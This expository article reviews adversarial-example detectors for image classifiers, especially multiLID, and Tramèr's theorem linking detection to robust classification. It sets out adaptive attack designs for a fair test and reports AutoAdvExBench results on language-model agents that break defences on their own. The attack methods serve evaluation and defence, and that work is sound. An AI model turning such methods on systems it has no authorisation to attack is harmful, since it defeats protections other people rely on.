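If multiLID caught every adversarial image within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, not just those that standard attacks produce, anyone could use it to build a classifier that labelled about 96% of test images correctly under any attack within 4/255. That is far better than any known classifier. This follows from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), which proves that a detector robust at distance ε yields a classifier robust at ε/2, although that classifier may take impossibly long to run.

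### Counting a detector's errors

The theorem treats the network and its detector as one system $f$, which either labels an image or rejects it. Rejection is written $\bot$. As before, the system must either reject each altered image within ε or give it the correct label $y$, but now it must also accept the clean image $x$ and label it correctly. The robust risk with detection is the probability that a random image fails this test:

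$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the distance measure between images, such as the L∞ norm. The robust accuracy with detection is 100% minus the risk.

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected every image would have a perfect score. Under this rule, that system has a risk of 100%.

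### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier has no option to reject, so it must label every image. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it does the following:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

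Suppose the detector is robust for $x$ at distance ε, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, it must give the label $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, since $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may stop at a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from the original:

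$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector accepted $x'$, so it must have labelled $x'$ as $y$. The classifier is therefore correct under every attack within ε/2 on every image for which the detector is robust at ε. Its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε, and it makes no more errors than the detector on clean images.

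Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because neither turns one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes to flipped bits, and correction again works at half the distance of detection.

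The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each, or about $10^{2931}$ images. A faster search might find an accepted image sooner, but it is not guaranteed to.

### The converse

A classifier robust at ε/2 also yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier would give any other image within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε and the detector accepts the altered image. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust for $x$, so it labels that point $y$. Because the detector accepted the altered image, that image must also have the label $y$.

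A detector built from a classifier also rejects any clean image that lies too close to a class boundary. If the classifier correctly labels 94% of clean images but only 74% under attack, the detector accepts and correctly labels 74% of clean images.

Tramèr checked the factor of two against certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within the budget can succeed. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. When the budgets were doubled, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. This close match supports using the theorem as a guide to what current methods can achieve, although it rests on only two pairs of results.

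### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a way to check the results of published detectors. Tramèr took 14 of them, estimated each one's robust accuracy with detection at ε, and compared it with the accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. Where a paper gave separate error rates, he used the bound

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}.$$

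This bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if the network mislabels it and the detector flags it. Calculating the bound requires error rates at a particular threshold, which a single AUC does not provide.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far better than any known. These 12 include the 2018 LID detector (though only for MNIST), the detector based on kernel density and uncertainty, the one based on Mahalanobis distance, and a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues that, like the LID detector, uses nearest neighbours. The table compares them with *The Odds Are Odd*, one of the two exceptions.

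| Detector | Data set | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε (%) | Best classifier at ε/2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99 | 72 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 (L2) | at least 74 | 0 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56 | 10 |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43 | 36 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81 | 59 |
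| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66 | 79 |

If the LID detector had been as robust as reported, it would have raised the best robust accuracy on MNIST at an L2 distance of 2.1 from 72% to 99%. The 99% figure probably comes from the designers' own adaptive attack, which failed on every MNIST image against a network with 99.29% clean accuracy.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison therefore shows what would follow if the results held against every attack, a claim the researchers may not have intended to make.

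The MNIST result for Raghuram and colleagues came from an adaptive attack, but it cannot be close to the worst case. The attack's budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace one genuine digit with another, which no detector could reliably flag.

A weak detector can also pass this check. *The Odds Are Odd* passed because its robust accuracy of 66% was below the 79% that classifiers had reached at half the perturbation budget. Yet the adaptive attack of 2020 had already cut its detection rate to zero. The other one that passed, an ImageNet detector, had a robust accuracy of 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier.

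### What multiLID's score would imply

Lorenz and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 detector on a network that labels 96% of clean test images correctly. At 8/255, multiLID made no errors on AutoAttack's images or on clean ones. If both error rates stayed at zero against every possible attack, the bound would give

$$R^{8/255}_{\text{adv-det}} \le 0\% + 0\% + 4\% = 4\%.$$

The system would then have a robust accuracy of at least 96% at 8/255, and by the theorem, it could be converted into a classifier at least 96% robust at 4/255. Sampling error would lower this figure only slightly, to 93% if the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were both 1.5%, the higher of the limits calculated earlier. The theorem would apply despite the random reference minibatch, since the proof extends to randomised systems, as Tramèr notes.

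Lorenz and colleagues do not claim near-perfect detection against every attack. The 96% figure follows only if their results extend to attacks they did not test.

For comparison, Tramèr put the best robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 at about 79%, for a 2021 classifier that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without external data. He used only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have lowered the figure slightly.

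The best current figures are for a larger budget, 8/255. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at that budget and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The network, which used 300 million synthetic images but no extra real ones, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The leaderboard seems to have changed little since then, as *VanillaBench* (2026) dates its 98 robust models for this budget to between 2018 and 2024. A later method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced that to 73.10%.

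RobustBench does not list CIFAR-10 results at 4/255, but the top network's accuracy at that budget must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images. A smaller budget can't make the attacker stronger, and even a perfectly robust network can't exceed its clean accuracy. The best 2021 entry by Rebuffi and colleagues without extra real images had 64.58% at 8/255 and 88.50% on clean images, so their 79% at 4/255 is about three-fifths of the way between the two. The same proportion would put the 2024 network at roughly 86%, though a network trained specifically for 4/255 might do better.

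The multiLID network was not trained against attacks, and an undefended network of the same design has 0% robust accuracy on the leaderboard at 8/255. For near-perfect detection to hold against every attack, adding a random forest that uses neighbour distances would have to raise robust accuracy from 0% to 96%. Six years of work on robust training raised the record from 44% to 74%.

### Is 96% impossible?

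The theorem implies that either a detector such as multiLID amounts to a breakthrough in robust classification or its results do not hold against every attack. It doesn't establish which, so it doesn't refute multiLID or any other detector. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the results of most simple detectors do not hold against every attack, but this is a judgement based on how hard robust classification has proved to be.

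Some images limit what a system can achieve at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong, either under AutoAttack or through ordinary error. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that they no longer fitted their original labels. They estimated that people would label about 90% of the whole attacked test set correctly, close to the limit they predicted for networks with unlimited training.

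That 90% ceiling doesn't apply to a classifier at 4/255, because smaller changes should make fewer images invalid, or to a detector at 8/255, because a detector may reject an invalid image instead of labelling it. But 39% of the invalid images, or nearly 3% of the test set, clearly showed an object of a different class, and a detector with 96% robust accuracy would still have to reject most of them.

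### Does the inefficiency matter?

Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing time would make robust classification easy, and thinks the obstacle is too little data. Robust training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. On that view, an classifier with 96% robust accuracy would be surprising even if it were inefficient, because the theorem's classifier needs no more training images than the detector did.

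Later work showed that computation can make up for some of the missing data. Bartoldson and colleagues improved on the 2021 results without adding real images, by generating far more synthetic ones and using more than $10^{21}$ operations for training. But their projections suggest that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. All this computation goes into training, whereas the theorem's classifier needs its extra computation when it labels an image.

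Extra computation at that stage can help in at least some artificial problems. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and covers generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. It doesn't show that a long search would help to label photographs.

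The theorem also sets no limit on the attacker's computing power, so the detector must withstand every altered image that exists, including images no one could find in practice. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a system that is secure in practice but does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not apply to it. Each genuine input carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature, which exists but would take an exhaustive search to find.

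MultiLID has no comparable protection. An attacker who knows the network, the forest and the source of the reference images can compute the score of any image. The forest makes gradient descent harder, but no one has proved that finding an adversarial image that the detector accepts is infeasible.

The theorem also assumes that the defender fixes the system before seeing the attacked images. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and let the defender adjust the model using the unlabelled test images, including the altered ones. The defender also rejected images too close to a class boundary, which is the rule from the converse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper reported a robust accuracy of 73.9% with rejection, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. Given the theorem, a classifier at 4/255 seems a better comparison,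 and the 79% from 2021 is already higher than 73.9%. The gain from rejection may therefore be smaller than it looks.

### Attackers limited to known tools

The theorem does not apply to a detector that faces only known attack tools, because the search step in the proof can fail. Suppose a detector rejects everything AutoAttack produces at its default settings but accepts some other adversarial images within 8/255. When the classifier built from this detector receives one of AutoAttack's images, it searches nearby for an image the detector accepts. It may find one of the other adversarial images and return the wrong label, even though no existing tool would have produced that image.

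MultiLID's perfect scores on such tools are therefore compatible with the much lower accuracy of the best robust classifiers.

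## Have later dimension-based detectors been tested against attackers who know them?

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on multiLID, although Lorenz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its robustness to disguised images still needed checking. Its perfect scores and the lower ones in Lorenz's thesis were all measured on oblivious attacks. Researchers have used knowledge of how some related detectors work to attack them. Those attacks had weaknesses, but one pushed an LID detector's AUC below chance.

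### GradID and the gradients of the weights

*GradID* measures dimension in a different space, that of the network's gradients. During training, a network computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to fit an example better. After training, GradID computes these gradients for each image and treats them together as one point. To save time, it uses only the final layer's weights.

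GradID is based on the premise that adversarial images sit in narrow dips of the loss, where a tiny change to the image changes the loss greatly. This should confine their weight gradients to fewer directions, so adversarial examples should have a lower dimension than natural images. Ma and colleagues expected the opposite for activations.

The detector checks one image at a time:

1. Compute the weight gradients for a reference set of clean images and estimate the dimension of that set.
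2. Add the new image's gradient to the set and estimate the dimension again.
3. Flag the image if the new estimate falls outside the normal range, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the values for 1,000 other clean images.

The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, GradID compressed each gradient to ten numbers, then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator with ten neighbours.

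| Attack | Settings | Caught on CIFAR-10 (%) | Caught on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.008 | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | ε = 0.01, 40 steps | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| BIM | ε = 0.03, 10 steps | 98.4 | 86.2 |
| DeepFool | 20 steps | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | κ = 2, 500 steps | 100.0 | 87.6 |

These figures are the shares of adversarial images caught, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate beside them. Under the percentile rule, a fifth of the clean images used to set the range lie outside it, so the detector should flag about 20% of clean images. Ten rival detectors did worse on CIFAR-10, but the comparison means little without their false-alarm rates. The abstract mentions AutoAttack, but the paper tests GradID against it only on SVHN, where its overall accuracy was 85.4%.

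A more serious problem concerns the label. The loss depends on which label the network is supposed to give, and the printed algorithm takes the image's label as an input, having defined the loss with the true one. For the final layer's weights $W$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,h^{\top},$$

where $h$ holds the activations of the last hidden layer, $p$ the class probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with 1 in the position of label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the network gives 99% to the correct class of a clean image and 1% to one other class. The length of $p - e_y$ is then about 0.014. If an attack reverses those two probabilities and $y$ is still the true label, the length is about 1.40, a hundred times as large. Almost any statistic of the gradients could detect that difference.

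In practice, a defender doesn't know the true label. A defender who did could catch every successful attack by comparing that label with the network's answer, and wouldn't need a detector. If the gradient is computed with the predicted label instead, it is small for a confidently misclassified image, just as it is for a confidently classified clean one.

The experiments may not have used true labels in this way. In a separate test on whole batches of images, the paper reports that the average gradient size often failed to distinguish clean batches from attacked ones, which is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold difference. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with predicted labels would show how much of the result depends on true labels.

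GradID focuses on non-adaptive attacks and, in its conclusion, leaves adaptive ones to future work. If the detector uses predicted labels, its formula suggests that an attacker could evade it by altering an image to match a natural image's activations in the last hidden layer. The two images would then have the same probabilities, and therefore the same weight gradient. Sabour and colleagues achieved close matches in that layer on CaffeNet, but nobody seems to have tried this against GradID.

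### A white-box test that pulled the wrong way

An older detector did face an attack designed around it. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, combined neighbour distances with influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the network's loss on a given test image:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

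Here $z$ is a training image, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The formula identifies the training images that most helped the network reach its answer. These should be among a clean image's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, but farther away from an adversarial image. A logistic regression classifies the image as clean or adversarial using the distances and neighbour ranks of the most helpful and most harmful training images.

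Cohen and colleagues also tested plain LID, which gives an independent check on the multiLID experiments. On CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer ResNet, LID's AUC was 51.61% for DeepFool and 67.83% for Carlini-Wagner. Lorenz and colleagues found similarly poor results on CIFAR-100, so LID's weakness there is not limited to one network.

For their white-box test, Cohen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the method and the training images but not the weights of the logistic regression. The attacker minimised

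$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + D(x')\big),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer and $D$ adds up the distances between the altered image and the training images that were most helpful for the *original* image. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. LID's accuracy fell from 91.43% to 89.74%, although the attack did not target LID. Cohen and colleagues concluded that their detector was robust in a white-box setting.

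The attack's two aims conflict. The images that helped the network classify the original correctly probably belong mostly to its true class, so lowering $D$ pulls the altered image back towards the right label. A sensible attacker would instead move it towards images that support the wrong label. Cohen and colleagues recognised that their term was a compromise and explained that differentiating through the neighbour search was not feasible. Matching a natural image of the wrong class would have avoided the search. The small drop in accuracy therefore shows little about what a better attack would achieve.

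### An adaptive test of LID in 2026

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran the most informative later test. Their detector, GeoDetect, protects models that match images with text, such as CLIP. One version computes LID in several layers and combines the values with logistic regression, much as the 2018 LID detector did. Another uses an image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the image encoder's output.

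Their adaptive attacker maximises

$$L_{\text{main}} - \zeta \, s(x', B), \qquad \zeta = 0.1,$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary attack's objective, $s$ is either LID or the average distance, and $B$ is a batch of clean images. The detector then scores the altered image against a different batch, as it would in real use. The table gives AUCs in per cent for attacks on the image alone, using two sets of captioned photographs.

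| Model | Photographs | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack | Distance, ordinary attack | Distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | Flickr30k | 98.45 | 83.81 | 99.99 | 67.82 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | COCO | 99.54 | 93.14 | 99.97 | 74.47 |
| CLIP (transformer) | Flickr30k | 99.37 | 31.56 | 100.00 | 61.16 |
| CLIP (transformer) | COCO | 99.98 | 83.82 | 100.00 | 68.44 |
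| ALBEF | Flickr30k | 94.99 | 71.78 | 99.75 | 51.38 |
| ALBEF | COCO | 91.80 | 89.86 | 98.54 | 71.53 |
| TCL | Flickr30k | 90.88 | 77.15 | 96.10 | 51.27 |
| TCL | COCO | 89.32 | 88.70 | 98.01 | 74.19 |

The table doesn't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' general description of the detector as robust in this setting. The distance score fell almost to chance on two models, and LID fell far below chance on the transformer version of CLIP. LID held up much better than distance in most other rows, though this may be as much because LID is hard to minimise as because the detector is secure.

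The attack seems to have been weaker than it could have been. It computed LID from 20 neighbours, whereas the CLIP detectors used 100 out of a batch of 128, so the attacker was minimising a different score from the one those detectors used. Across all the attacks on LID, including those on text and images together, the adaptive version was easier to detect than the ordinary one in 5 of 20 comparisons. A competent attacker should never do worse by adapting, because they could always ignore the detector. All five cases involve ALBEF or TCL, and for those models the adaptive test also used smaller batches than the ordinary one, so the smaller batches may be partly responsible.

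An AUC of 31.56% also suggests that the attack overshot. It made adversarial images look less suspicious than clean ones, so a defender who noticed could reverse the score and get an AUC of about 68%. An attacker would do better to stop once an image's score was typical of clean images, as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density. AUCs also measure only how well the detector separates adversarial images from clean ones, so they don't show how many images fooled both the model and the detector.

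The paper supports its detector with a theorem that adversarial images lie farther, on average, from random clean images. The proof assumes an attacker who moves the distribution of adversarial images as far as possible from the clean one. An adaptive attacker tries to keep the two distributions close, so the theorem doesn't cover the attacker who matters most for security.

Researchers have also applied LID to text and speech. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses it to look for prompts written to manipulate language models. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks it through the layers of two speech models, comparing adversarial sound with harmless distortion of matched strength. The speech paper repeats the view that adversarial examples have abnormally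 high LID, although high-confidence adversarial images had already contradicted that view in 2018.

### What a fair test of multiLID would contain

A test has to fix its measure of success before anyone runs an attack. Let $s(x', B)$ be multiLID's score for an altered image with a random batch $B$, and let $T$ be the threshold that flags 1% of clean images the detector has never seen. The attack succeeds on an image $x$ with label $y$ if it finds one $x'$ for which

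$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}, \qquad f(x') \ne y \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x', B) < T.$$

Here $B$ must be a fresh batch that the attacker has not seen. The evaluators would start from images that the system labels correctly and accepts, and report the share on which at least one of their attacks succeeds. They should also keep the clean originals out of the reference batches, because including them may have affected the published scores.

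The attacker should know the network's weights, the layers and number of neighbours the detector uses, the trained forest, and the collection from which the detector draws its batches. Only the particular batches drawn stay secret, and the attacker can average over many draws.

The evaluators could start with a simple test that requires none of this knowledge. They could run the Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence parameter κ set to values from 0 to 40 and keep the images that stay within the budget. High-confidence examples were enough to defeat the 2018 detector, and Lu and colleagues found that training it on mixed values of κ did not fix the problem. If multiLID also failed this test, there would be little need for a more elaborate attack.

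Feature matching comes next, because it needs neither the forest nor the neighbour list. MultiLID reads 13 layers of its CIFAR-10 network, so the attack should match all of them together:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{\ell=1}^{13} w_\ell\, \|\phi_\ell(x') - t_\ell\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ denotes the activations in layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is that layer's weight. The target $t_\ell$ can come from the original image in early layers and from a natural image of another class in late layers. multiLID would then be most likely to detect the attack in the middle layers.

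To attack the score itself, the evaluators must work around the random forest's lack of a useful gradient. If a tree tests whether a value exceeds 0.4, raising that value from 0.30 to 0.35 doesn't change the result, so the evaluators can't tell from that step that raising it to 0.41 would.

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation, a general method for attacking a defence that contains a step $g$ with no useful gradient. The attacker finds a smooth function $h$ that gives roughly the same output as $g$. The attacker runs the defence forwards with the real $g$, so every later step receives the true values, but uses the derivative of $h$ when computing gradients backwards. If $g$ rounds each pixel to a coarser scale, for instance, its output stays close to its input, so the attacker can use $h(x) = x$, whose derivative is 1.

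For a forest, $h$ could replace each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for neighbour votes. With a steepness of 20, the test at 0.4 becomes $1/(1+e^{-20(v-0.4)})$. At $v = 0.35$ this equals 0.27 and has a slope of 3.9, so the attacker can tell which way to move $v$. Alternatively, $h$ could be a small neural network trained to imitate the forest's scores. In both cases, the attack must still fool the real forest to succeed.

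An attacker could also try the easier approach of first evading a logistic regression trained on the same multiLID values, then checking how many of those images the random forest also accepts. Logistic regression has an ordinary gradient, and in Lorenz's thesis it usually outperformed the forest on multiLID values.

Fooling the classifier and evading the detector at the same time takes some care, as the earlier attacks with fixed constants show. Selective gradient descent, which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also used, avoids the constant by alternating between the two objectives. The attacker follows the classifier's gradient while the label is still correct and the detector's gradient once the label is wrong. With any method, evaluators should confirm that the attack's success rate rises with the perturbation budget and reaches 100% when the perturbation is unlimited.

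### Why such tests are rare

Designing an adaptive attack takes specialised work and brings little reward. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues say reliable evaluation is limited because an expert has to build the attacks by hand. They tried to automate this work by searching over reusable parts of known attacks.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Published attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defences at once and to identify a new kind of mistake. If a detector fails in a familiar way, nobody may ever publish an attack on it, so the lack of one doesn't show that the detector is robust. The designers know enough to attack their own detector, but a successful attack would undermine the paper they hope to publish.

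Old code is another obstacle to testing. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. Most would not run even after a few hours of work on each, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They got the defences from 46 papers working.

### Whether AI agents make the tests cheaper

Those 46 papers supplied the main part of AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures whether language models can break defences on their own. It contains 51 defence implementations from the papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The model can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the defence and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images, keeping the changes within a fixed budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if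 its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

They built an agent that, in turn, runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends that attack to many steps. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations. It broke 13 of the 24 course exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of them but far fewer of the research implementations. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving the agent an earlier paper that had broken the defence did not help much.

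In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and that all their agents together broke 37%. These seem to be the latest published scores. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

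In the original experiments, an attempt to break one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees, depending on the model. More recently, *Claudini* (2026) described an AI agent that devised attacks on language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining their ideas. This approach suits attacks on detectors because a program can immediately check whether an image meets all the conditions for success.

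The benchmark includes the 2018 LID detector but not multiLID, GradID, GeoDetect or the influence-function detector. LID isn't named in its results. Four entries are labeled "Obfuscated Gradients" and appear to come from the code that Athalye and colleagues released, so LID may be one of them. The agents broke two of the four.

The 2025 agents' weaknesses make them look less promising for attacking multiLID. They often failed to find a smooth substitute for a non-differentiable step, and an attack on the forest would need one. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right repair, and an attack on the neighbour distances might well need such a repair. Feature matching avoids both problems, but an agent would have to think of using it.

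An agent's failure to break a defence is also poor evidence that the defence works. The benchmark includes the paper in which Lorenz and colleagues criticised AutoAttack, and the defence it takes from that paper appears to be their Fourier detector. The best agent lowered that defence's accuracy only from 81.1% to 80.1%. Yet in the paper's own tests, lowering AutoAttack's perturbation budget was enough to get nearly a fifth of CIFAR-10 images past one version of the defence.
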